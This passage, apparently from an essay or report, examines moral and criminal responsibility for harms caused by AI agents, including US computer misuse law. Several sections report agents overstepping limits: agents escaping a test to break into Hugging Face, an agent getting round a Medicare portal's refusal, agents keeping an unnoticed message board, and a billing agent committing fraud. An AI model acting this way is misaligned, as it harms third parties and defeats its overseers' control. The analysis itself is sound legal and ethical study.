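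Tracing risks making someone responsible for every harm that an agent causes, because there is always an earlier human choice behind it, if only the choice to build the agent. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher rejects the idea that building any highly autonomous machine is reckless or grossly negligent in itself. He points out that people do not blame the makers of other useful devices whenever someone misuses one, and argues that it would be unfair to blame designers for behaviour beyond their reasonable expectations. Tracing therefore works only when the earlier choice was wrong given what the person knew then. In the vaccine case, the wholesaler's choice looks worse because it had read the published report. Before that, giving the agents unrestricted access to the internet might have been an innocent mistake.

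Danaher also considers a proposal modeled on the military, where commanders answer for their troops. Senior managers of a company that releases autonomous robots would know in advance that they must answer for whatever the robots do, and would presumably be more careful. Marcus Schulzke makes a related reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the chain of command already provides a way to determine responsibility for autonomous weapons.

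Danaher worries that command responsibility can punish people who do not deserve it. His example is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Americans executed in 1946 for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know of the crimes. Command responsibility also fits badly where there is no hierarchy. For example, a programmer can publish an agent tool that strangers modify and run, and none of them commands the others.

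If everyone's earlier choices were reasonable, there is nothing to trace blame back to. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think that this can be acceptable, which amounts to denying premise 6. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes Simpson and Müller's comparison of AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse although nobody was careless. Society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and have kept it low for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas its meaning for AI is in dispute, so the comparison assumes what it needs to prove.

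I think published warnings gradually help settle the dispute, because each one makes it harder for the next deployer to say that nobody knew what precautions to take.

Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome. He reasoned that certain moral choices are tragic whichever way a person decides, and that handing them to a machine can spare someone the burden, but only if we accept that nobody is then responsible. That may be reasonable when deciding which of two patients gets the last hospital bed, but it does not help the wholesaler, whose employee faced no dilemma and only wanted to find a parcel.

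### Owing an answer without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that this driver deserves no blame, but that the parents are entitled to ask him what happened. He has to explain, acknowledge his part and assure them that he took care. He would wrong them if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

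Kiener builds this on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a parent has good reason to take the children to the beach today and fails to, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener thinks that when care fails to prevent a death, the next best thing includes giving an answer.

Premise 1 may therefore be right about blame and wrong about responsibility in general. Kiener concludes that AI creates too much responsibility instead of too little, because engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users all contribute to an AI accident and all have duties to guard against it. But victims cannot practically demand answers from everyone, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. One solution is for someone to take responsibility voluntarily, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable.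 Anthropic did something similar when it wrote that it would approach the repairs after its test intrusions as if it alone were responsible.

In the vaccine case, the developer's report strengthens the clinic's claim to an answer from the developer, because it shows that the developer recognised the type of harm it ought to guard against. Giving the clinic a copy of the report would do little to meet that claim.

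The philosopher David Shoemaker does not accept that this is real responsibility. He says the lorry driver is not answerable because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener's boldest claim is that a fair system of answers would make blame unnecessary unless the answers revealed some fault. I find this too hopeful. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long explanations, but an explanation is a small burden compared with the harm it explains. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can routinely escape blame have less reason to prevent the next accident.

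### One gap, several, or none

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects premise 5. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt AI because of the gap and with optimists who propose to bridge it, since both assume that technology has created one. In *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, a Philosophical Disquisitions podcast interview with Danaher, Tigard separates three aspects of responsibility: attribution, accountability and answerability. These can apply separately, so someone who is not a proper target for anger or sanctions might still owe the clinic reasons.

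If the wholesaler's managers read the warning and ignored it, Tigard's view is easy to accept, because people would know how to react to them. It is less convincing where nobody in the chain did anything people would criticise, because flexible habits of blame help only if there is someone to apply them to.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that the usual debate is too crude, but they think there are at least four responsibility gaps, with different causes. Blame is only one of the things that can be missing, and a published warning affects each gap differently.

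| Gap | What is missing | The vaccine case, with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | The gap narrows, because the wholesaler knew the risk or could easily have known it. |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another why something happened | The gap remains. The report describes a tendency, but the staff still cannot say why this agent altered this booking. |
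| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision to citizens | The gap does not arise for a private wholesaler. If a health ministry ran the agents, citizens could ask what it had done about the warning. |
| Active responsibility | People who understand their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The gap may widen if the developer's staff treat publication as the end of their duty. |

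New York's MyCity chatbot is an example of the public gap, since nobody at City Hall wrote the illegal advice it gave. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are wary of claims that a single measure, such as a more explainable model or a new liability rule, can close all four gaps. They propose "meaningful human control", which means treating people, organisation and software as one system and designing it to respond to human reasons and suit human abilities. They only sketch this proposal and do not test it on agents that delegate to other agents.

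### Many hands and the responsibility of groups

Some responsibility gaps are older than AI: in 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands among government officials. Chains of AI agents add more contributors, some of them not human. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues note that many hands make accountability hard to track in large systems of agents, and that central oversight may not be possible.

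Danaher's view is roughly that blame for harm caused by robots is divided among the people who build them. Because the teams are large, each member bears at most a small share of already weakened blame. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in rejecting the idea that each person's blame shrinks as more people are involved. If two assassins fire at once and either bullet would have killed, each is fully responsible for the death, and neither can point to the other as an excuse.

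Agent chains usually resemble a different case, in which the victim dies only if both bullets hit. The vaccines spoiled because of the model's tendency to work around refusals, the wholesaler's broad permissions and the haulage company's unprotected page, and they would not have spoiled if any one of these had been missing. How much responsibility each party bears depends on what causing something means. If it means supplying the force that brings about a death, each assassin supplied only part of it and is less responsible than a lone killer. If it means making the difference between life and death, each assassin did that and is no less responsible than a lone killer. Kiener leaves this open, because on either theory each contributor must still answer for the whole death.

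Christian List and Philip Pettit take another approach to the problem of many hands in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. For that, it must face a morally significant choice, be able to weigh the considerations on each side, and have enough control to choose. Premise 3 could then be true of every individual even if the company is to blame.

A group's judgement cannot always be found by adding up its members' judgements. Suppose a company will run a risky test only if the sandbox is secure and the monitoring works, and three managers vote on each condition separately. Ana thinks both conditions hold, Ben trusts only the sandbox, and Chloe trusts only the monitoring. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company goes ahead, even though Ben and Chloe each believe that one of the conditions fails. Most of the managers therefore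 do not share the company's judgement that the test is safe.

At OpenAI, the people who responded on 27 June had seen the agents' message board, but the leaders of incident response say they were unaware of it. A company can be to blame for having no procedure that gets such information to the people who need it, even if every employee did their job acceptably. The same is true of a wholesaler whose purchasing department files the developer's report while its technicians set the agents' permissions without reading it. Blaming the company for its procedures seems to me the best answer for most agent chains, because the decisions that matter in them are usually about procedures.

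It has limits. A sole user such as Andrew, the man with the gym bookings, has no organisation behind him. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that agents can form group agents, much as people form companies, with aims that differ from those of any member. If agents that belong to different firms act as a group, that group has no board of directors, and premise 4 applies to it as much as to a single agent.

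### Nobody fit to punish

Danaher thinks the serious problem is punishment. Compensation is fairly easy to arrange through strict liability or insurance funds, he argues, but retribution requires a culpable person who deserves to suffer. He cites psychological research by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people punish in proportion to wrongdoing and blameworthiness, even when they say they favour deterrence. As robots cause more harm, he argues, people will look for someone who deserves punishment and often find no one. He calls this the retribution gap.

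Danaher thinks people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. He would spare manufacturers because their robots learn to behave in ways that the manufacturers neither intended nor expected. But a developer that has published a warning can hardly claim to be surprised. The report in the vaccine case therefore removes his main reason for thinking that no one is culpable, though it does not show that anyone was reckless. A manager who read the report might deserve punishment for removing sensible limits to save time, but not if they imposed such limits and were unlucky.

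The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues, against premise 4, that there are reasons to punish the machine itself. Danaher considers a cruder version, in which people treat robots as if they were human and feel satisfied when the robots suffer. He gives the example of Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British television comedy, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. This may relieve Fawlty's feelings, but it has no effect on the car's behavior. Danaher thinks it would be worse if a company designed its robots to attract the blame that belongs to the company.

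Companies are also unsatisfying targets for blame. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis many people wanted individual bankers to suffer, and fines on the banks were not enough for them. This suggests that people will keep pressing for a person to blame, and that they may blame the wrong one. It does not refute List and Pettit, since a company may be guilty even when the public would rather see a person on trial.

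### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), studied accidents in complex automated systems and how the media covered them. She found that a person who had little control over what the system did may be held responsible. EPIC, an association of ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame.

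The usual example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber self-driving test car struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian and made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking off while its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The Board gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor.

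Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of probation. After Herzberg's death, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. These attacks resemble the vigilantism that Danaher expects when the law finds nobody the public considers guilty.

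Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because a safety driver's whole job is to watch the road, and an attentive one might have braked. But the way the blame was divided fits Elish's description. Uber made the choices that turned one person's lapse into a death, yet only Vasquez was convicted.

Experiments suggest that people's blame depends on features that should not matter. Danaher reports two studies by Pamela Hinds and her colleagues. In the first, from 2004, people held robots less responsible the less human they looked. In the second, from 2006, Taemie Kim and Hinds found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Danaher objects that neither a human shape nor an explanation changes what the robot was capable of. Both studies are old and involve physical robots, so they are weak evidence about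 how people would judge a wholesaler, a developer and a string of software agents. But if the effect of autonomy carries over, people harmed by agent chains may be too ready to blame the agents and too slow to ask who set the agents' permissions.

A published warning can create a crumple zone by itself. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, written after the summer's intrusions, Mark Burgess (2026) argues that responsibility lies downstream, with whoever accepts a service they could have refused. In his view, an agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility for it, and the end user has the final responsibility for using the whole chain. He warns against the instinct to look for a scapegoat and allows that a negligent policy anywhere in the chain can shift the balance of blame. He also concedes that people accept terms and conditions with "only half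 a thought".

That concession weakens the principle considerably. Someone can be free to refuse a service without understanding it or being able to control it once it runs. In the Hugging Face case, no supervisor could have read the agents' messages as fast as they arrived. If the developer tells users in its report to monitor their agents at all times, the wholesaler's employee is in a worse position than Vasquez, who could at least watch the road and brake. The employee asked a sensible question about a late shipment and probably never saw the report. The report should count against the managers who received it and decided what the agents could reach.

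## Why does criminal law struggle when no human had a guilty mind?

A manager who reads that AI agents tend to work around refusals, and then gives them unrestricted access to the company's systems, may well deserve blame. But to punish that manager, a prosecutor must prove a crime, and nearly every serious crime requires both a forbidden act and a matching guilty mind, or mens rea.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested at a Senate hearing replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the long accounts of OpenAI's summer incidents. He said the result would read like an indictment with a confession inside it. An employee who did those things would have supplied both the act and the state of mind, whereas an agent supplies only the act.

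A 2025 article on Mondaq, a website that republishes lawyers' commentary, describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that uses an agent to assign billing codes to its treatments and invoice the federal government. The agent is told to maximise receipts and obey the law. After a few months it calculates that the hospital cannot survive on its income and starts choosing codes that overstate the treatments. The government pays too much, so a forbidden act has taken place, but health care fraud requires someone to carry out the scheme "knowingly and willfully". The agent's conduct closely resembles that, but software cannot stand trial. The managers can be tried, but they did not know about the false codes. At worst they supervised the agent carelessly, which does not amount to fraud.

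This is the mens rea gap. It is narrower than the responsibility gap that philosophers describe, because the managers may deserve blame, and the hospital may have to repay the money, even if no one is guilty of a crime. Several older rules let courts convict a person who did not carry out the act, or a company that has no mind of its own. But these rules mostly assume that someone had a guilty mind, and they let the court link that mind to the act or the company.

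### Crimes committed through someone else

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the old English case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. Her act killed the child, but she did not know about the poison and was not convicted. Saunders was guilty of murder. Lawyers call someone in the wife's position an innocent agent, a person the real criminal uses as an instrument.

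An AI agent can easily take the wife's place. A user who orders an agent to empty a stranger's bank account is as guilty as one who does it by hand. When nobody planned the harm, though, nobody has the criminal intention that made Saunders guilty. Andrew, in the fitness-class case, asked whether his agent could move him up a waiting list. OpenAI did tell its agents to break into software, but only inside its own test, which it was entitled to run. Saunders was guilty of killing a child he had not meant to hurt because he had intended to kill somebody else. OpenAI planned a lawful test, so a court has no criminal intention to transfer to the harm to Hugging Face.

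Charging the developer as an accomplice would be harder still. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for legal practitioners, American accomplice liability requires acting with the purpose of making the crime succeed. Knowing that a customer may be a criminal and serving them like any other is usually not enough. In 2014, prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that officials had repeatedly warned the company. The prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

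Krook is mainly interested in a complication, which is that agents can now hire people. On a platform called RentAHuman, agents post physical jobs. One listing asked somebody to meet the agent's owner at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could split a crime into errands just as dull and give each to a different worker, or "tasker", none of whom would recognise the whole. Krook goes through five scenarios under English law and reaches these conclusions about the people involved:

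| Scenario | User | Developer | Human tasker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent told to make money sets up an illegal pyramid scheme on its own initiative | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if they knew |
| A user gets round an agent's safeguards and orders a crime | Liable | Possibly liable, if reckless | Liable if they knew or shut their eyes to it |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable in practice | Unlikely | Liable if they knew |
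| Several users instruct one agent | Depends on what each intended | Unlikely | Liable if they knew or shut their eyes to it |
| One user's agents recruit further agents | Depends on what the user intended | Very unlikely | Liable if they knew |

When the user is anonymous, the problem is evidence as much as law. The user may have ordered the crime, or the agent may have committed it without being told to, and a prosecutor cannot tell which without the user's instructions. The same doubt helps the developer. Often the tasker is the only person the police can find, and Krook expects the police to have a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible. The tasker would then be in much the same position as Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber safety driver, but with even less control over events.

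When agents recruit other agents, each new layer takes the harm further from what the user asked for. Krook compares the structure to a terrorist organisation whose cells know only their own part. The agents may also run on models from different companies, and each company can say it could not have foreseen how the models would combine.

Krook counts 20 outcomes, of which one is clear liability, ten depend on what someone knew or intended, and nine are no liability. The gap is narrower than this count suggests, because five of the nine concern the AI agent, which can never be liable, and a crime does not need every participant to be guilty. It is more useful to ask whether each scenario contains at least one person whom a court could convict. The pyramid scheme is the worst by that test, since only a tasker who knew could be guilty. Krook assumes that the developer in that scenario did not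 foresee the behaviour, but this assumption is getting weaker as developers publish their incidents.

### When a company is guilty

Corporate crime seems a promising model for AI because courts convict companies, which have no minds, but the American rule still requires an employee who committed the crime. The rule goes back to *New York Central*, a 1909 Supreme Court case in which a railroad's assistant traffic manager had arranged illegal rebates for favoured customers. The Court held that a company can be guilty of crimes that its employees, even quite junior ones, commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. As the Mondaq article notes, a federal appeals court held in 2009 that a company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. No employee had such intent in the hospital example, so the rule would reach the hospital only if courts counted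 the AI agent as an employee, as the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed.

Some American courts have gone further and added together what different employees knew. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (May 2026), cite *Bank of New England*, a 1987 appeal, for this approach. It matters for OpenAI because its on-call staff saw the agents' message board on 27 June while, by the company's account, the leaders of incident response were unaware of it. A court that pooled their knowledge could treat OpenAI as having known about the board. But the staff had seen agents moving through OpenAI's own network, and pooling what employees knew does not show that anyone decided to enter Hugging Face.

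Krook explains that, under the traditional English test, only someone who represents a company's "controlling mind and will", in practice a director or one of a few senior managers, can make it guilty of an offence that requires a state of mind. What OpenAI's on-call staff knew would not count under that test. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened it for offences such as fraud and bribery, so that a company is guilty if a senior manager commits one while acting within their authority. More people's guilt now counts, but at least one of them must still be guilty.

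Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closer. When an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a prosecutor can attribute that state of mind to a company by proving that it authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecutor can do this without showing that any director had a guilty mind, for example by proving that the company's corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance.

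In the Medicare case, for example, prosecutors could point out that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for going outside their permitted tools, and that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in May. It is debatable whether this amounts to a culture that tolerated hacking, since OpenAI had forbidden the access. The culture provisions can supply the missing state of mind, but the Code also requires an employee, agent or officer of the company to have carried out the physical act. In law an agent is normally a person, so a court would have to decide whether a program's act is the company's.

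Krook draws on systems intentionality, a newer Australian idea that the legal scholar Elise Bant has developed. On this view, a company's intentions lie in its systems, policies and practices, including automated ones. Two High Court judges reasoned along these lines in *Productivity Partners* (2024), a consumer-protection case about a college that had removed checks from its enrolment process. Krook would infer a reckless state of mind from an AI company's poor safety culture and missing tests. The idea suits companies that build agents, because their relevant choices are nearly always about systems. But *Productivity Partners* was a civil case, and Krook accepts that using the idea against AI companies would require changes to the law.

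### How much must the defendant have known?

Prosecutors have a better chance of proving recklessness, which does not require anyone to have wanted or expected the particular harm. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay therefore look for the guilty mind in the decision to deploy the system rather than at the moment of the harm. In the hospital case, that decision was the managers' choice to put an agent in charge of billing, although they never chose to send false invoices.

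The difficulty is how specific a defendant's awareness of the danger must be, which Just Security's guide illustrates with three American cases. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Ford Pinto. They argued that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and preferred to save money, but the jury acquitted. In the Uber case, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. But a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after two powerful dogs she kept killed a neighbour in a San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had threatened people or animals or got out of control about 30 times. People had advised Knoller to muzzle them, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. The California Supreme Court later held that the murder charge required awareness of endangering another person's life.

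Just Security concludes that awareness of general risks is unlikely to make an AI developer criminally liable. Prosecutors would probably need evidence like that in Knoller's case, showing that the developer received repeated, credible warnings of a specific danger and refused to take feasible precautions.

A company's own published risk report therefore proves less than it seems to. The developer in the vaccine example had warned that its agents sometimes look for another way in after a refusal. The report proves that somebody at the company knew of this tendency, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the people who approved the release knew it too, and that going ahead was unjustifiable. The report may help the defence on the question of justification, because publishing a warning and recommending restrictions is some evidence of taking a risk seriously. Broader disclosures prove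 even less. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. That warning shows awareness of a legal uncertainty, but not knowledge that a particular test is dangerous.

Internal records matter more than published reports. OpenAI's decision to restart its cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after finding the compromised server, is much closer to Knoller's situation than anything in those reports. The main difference is that OpenAI spent the two days making repairs, and a jury that thought this was a serious attempt to fix the problem would probably acquit.

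A company might also avoid looking for problems if reports of them could be used to convict it. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly prevents this. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is not. Gervais and Nay argue that a company may be wilfully blind if it deliberately declines to test how its system behaves under stress. The doctrine does not apply to companies that never suspected a problem, which will include some deployers.

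### Does each incident make the next prosecution easier?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case over the Hugging Face intrusion would succeed. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That test is stricter than the Model Penal Code's test for recklessness and closer to knowledge. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of disaster and goes ahead without a good reason can be reckless. Calo's prediction may still be right, but his standard makes a prosecution look harder than it would be.

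Nearly the opposite view comes from Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, who told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents might behave that way. After a second, third or fourth, a repeat would be "at a minimum knowing". This goes too far, since knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that this agent will escape from this test. The argument is much stronger for recklessness, where the only knowledge required is awareness of a serious risk.

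Companies can most plausibly claim surprise about intrusions that happened before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, which include the Medicare break-in and most of the others known so far. Calo also expects foreseeability to be easier to prove from now on, but he was speaking of future lawsuits, where the burden of proof is lower than in criminal cases.

California disputes that OpenAI was surprised even in July. Johnson reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit on 16 November accusing the company of obstructing state investigations and lacking proper safeguards. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. These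 are allegations in a civil case, but if the evidence supports them, the record would start to resemble Knoller's 30 incidents. However, "missed" warnings would suggest negligence, and a prosecutor would want evidence that somebody read the warnings and ignored them.

Another obstacle is that recklessness may not be enough for a conviction when the harm is to data and computer systems, which is mostly what agents have harmed so far. The main American hacking statute, for example, requires intentional access. All three of Just Security's cases, by contrast, involved a death, and the law has long punished reckless killing. Gervais and Nay suggest new endangerment offences that would punish deploying an agent in a way that creates an unjustifiable risk, whether or not harm follows. The Model Penal Code already contains an offence of reckless endangerment, but it covers only danger of death or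 serious injury. It might apply to a company that put an unreliable agent in charge of hospital drugs, but not to one whose agents stole credentials.

Prosecutors also have to want to bring a case. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly, but would have to decide whether to make an example of one (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The FBI director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. None of the laboratories in the known cases created models for that purpose.

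### Treating the agent's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay think the law can use an agent's apparent purposes without pretending it has a mind. They argue that courts infer intentions from conduct, since they never observe them directly, and attribute intentions to companies because doing so is useful. The decision to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional should therefore depend on the legal purpose, and the same conduct might count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law. They propose five factors: how much initiative the system takes, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design induces people to rely on it, how opaque its workings are, and how risky the setting is. The legal consequences fall on the people and companies behind the system.

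Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments. In fifty trials, an agent had to build a small web server while the environment broke in various ways, with missing software, refused permissions and corrupted settings. The agent never swapped its goal for an easier one, and it succeeded most often when all the failures occurred at once, because it then had to abandon its first approach. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. They conclude that deployers who know about such behaviour cannot easily call its consequences accidental.

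The negotiation result supports them better than the server result does, because the agent could build the server without breaking any rule, and customers pay for persistence at honest work. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed and ran the experiments with little human steering, which is a reason for someone to repeat them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures are stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

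Gervais and Nay do not use their factors to find criminal guilt. They refuse to attribute mens rea to a machine, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish one, and they want criminal law to remain a "backstop". Their theory answers a company's claim that it has nothing to do with its agent's conduct, but it does not help a prosecutor who cannot show that anyone was reckless.

The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that courts judge whether the AI had the necessary intent, then hold the company that deployed it liable as though the company had acted itself. OpenAI, for example, would count as having hacked Hugging Face. This would solve the problem of attributing a crime when no human had a guilty mind, but it could convict a company whose staff had all behaved reasonably.

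Any rule that depends on an agent's intent needs a way to detect it. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a measure they call the Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators would give a system tasks and score its behaviour from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting actions that nobody requested
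- temporal commitment, or persisting over time and through interruptions
- coherence, or choosing steps that fit the goal

The average of the five scores places the system at one of five levels, from level 0 (below 1) to level 4 (3.6 or more). Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an imaginary contract-drafting assistant would score about 3.0, which is level 3, and suggest a lawyer should then have to approve its key clauses.

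Chiappetta and Mahari designed the test to decide how much supervision a system needs, and it would be a poor guide to guilt. An agent that scores 0 for foresight and 4 on every other dimension averages 3.2, which puts it on the same level as an agent that scores 3 on everything. Criminal lawyers would see the two as very different, because foresight of harm is central to most kinds of mens rea. They admit that nobody has validated the test and that systems might behave differently when someone is scoring them. In a criminal case, the test might be most useful against the company that deployed the agent. If the company measured a high level and then left the agent unsupervised, it would have created unusually good evidence of its own awareness.

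### The case against convicting without fault

Legislators could remove this difficulty by dropping the mens rea requirement and making the harm itself a crime. Krook favours strict liability offences for developers whose agents cause risks to society as a whole. Krook compares these developers to chemical companies that let pollutants escape, and argues that such offences encourage vigilance.

The main objection is that a conviction condemns defendants as well as penalising them, and condemning people who did nothing wrong is unjust even when it is useful. American constitutional law partly supports this objection. According to the Mondaq article, courts generally require some personal blameworthiness before the state can imprison someone, and merely holding a responsible position is not enough. An Iowa court reasoned that convicting one person for another's act is acceptable only if the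 penalty is slight, the conviction carries no damaging stigma and the defendant was at least negligent. There are exceptions, such as the rule that makes corporate officers strictly liable for misdemeanours under federal food and drug law, but that model could hardly justify a ten-year sentence for health care fraud.

Deterrence is also less certain than it seems. The threat of punishment can make a company take more care, but once the company has taken all reasonable care, the threat can only make it release less or stop. Krook concedes that more than twenty years of research on attacks against AI systems has not eliminated the methods that defeat safeguards. If some failures are unavoidable, a strict offence works like a tax on the activity, except that the company also gets a criminal record.

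Krook also proposes strict liability for users and taskers where the risk is common knowledge. This condition reintroduces fault, since ignoring a widely known risk is careless. The proposal would also direct punishment at the people with the least control, and a tasker is much easier to prosecute than an unknown user or a distant developer.

The Mondaq article mentions a compromise of lowering the required fault to negligence or gross negligence for some offences. A failure-to-prevent offence would similarly punish companies for lacking reasonable safeguards. Under either approach, the hospital in the billing example could be guilty if it had never checked the agent's codes against its patients' records. It could avoid guilt by checking them, which would be no defence to a strict liability offence.

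## Do computer misuse laws reach an agent that breaks in on its own?

Until legislators create a failure-to-prevent offence for intrusions by AI agents, prosecutors have to work with ordinary hacking laws. In the United States, the main one is the 1984 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue. If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, the case would be simple. In Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, the legal journalist Joe Patrice compares the offence with OpenAI's announcement and finds almost everything a prosecutor needs except a person who meant to break in.

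When an agent breaks into a computer on its own, it is often easy to settle whether it had permission. It is harder to say who entered the computer and whether they meant to, and the Act is fairly narrow on those points. Critics usually complain that the Act covers too much. Patrice recalls Aaron Swartz, who faced 13 felony counts and up to 35 years in prison for bulk-downloading academic articles that he had the right to read. But disputes like that are about what counts as permission.

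### What a prosecutor has to prove

The basic offence, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Almost any computer on the internet is "protected". A foreign one can be too, if its use affects American commerce or communications, so Australia's Medicare portal might qualify.

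The information need not be valuable, although the maximum sentence rises from one year to five if it is worth more than $5,000. Bruce Schneier quotes Hugging Face's timeline of the attack in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the ExploitGym test, but they also took credentials and private code, which is more than enough to count as obtaining information.

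Permission has to come from whoever runs the computer. OpenAI could authorise its agents to attack its own test machines, but not to attack Hugging Face. The fitness-class case is less clear. The law firm Ropes & Gray says recent decisions have narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they take information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to see. Ropes & Gray concludes that the Act protects data best when the data is behind a technical barrier such as a login.

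The gym's booking software did not prevent one customer from cancelling another's place. If the case arose in the United States, the defence could therefore argue that nothing was off limits. But the Medicare portal denied the agent access, and the agent then found a way around the restriction.

Section 1030(a)(5) adds three offences for people who cause damage, which the Act defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or systems. Copying a file probably does not count, because the original stays as it was. The agents' change to one of Hugging Face's source repositories probably does. The three offences differ in what the defendant must have intended:

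- Under (a)(5)(A), a person knowingly sends a program or command and "intentionally causes damage". Nobody has to enter a computer for this offence. The maximum sentence for a first offence is usually ten years if the harm is serious.
- Under (a)(5)(B), a person intentionally enters a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage". The maximum is five years if the harm is serious.
- Under (a)(5)(C), a person intentionally enters a computer without permission and causes damage and loss, even if they took care to avoid both. The maximum for a first offence is one year.

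Serious harm includes losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, and damage to ten or more computers. Hugging Face could easily show $5,000 of loss, since the Act counts the cost of responding to an intrusion. According to Patrice, the company had to rebuild compromised machines, replace its secret keys and hire outside forensic specialists.

### The worm of 1988

The case that shows how these offences work is nearly as old as the Act. In October 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, began writing a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was. It could get in through errors in two common programs, by guessing passwords, or through a feature that let trusted users move between machines without a password.

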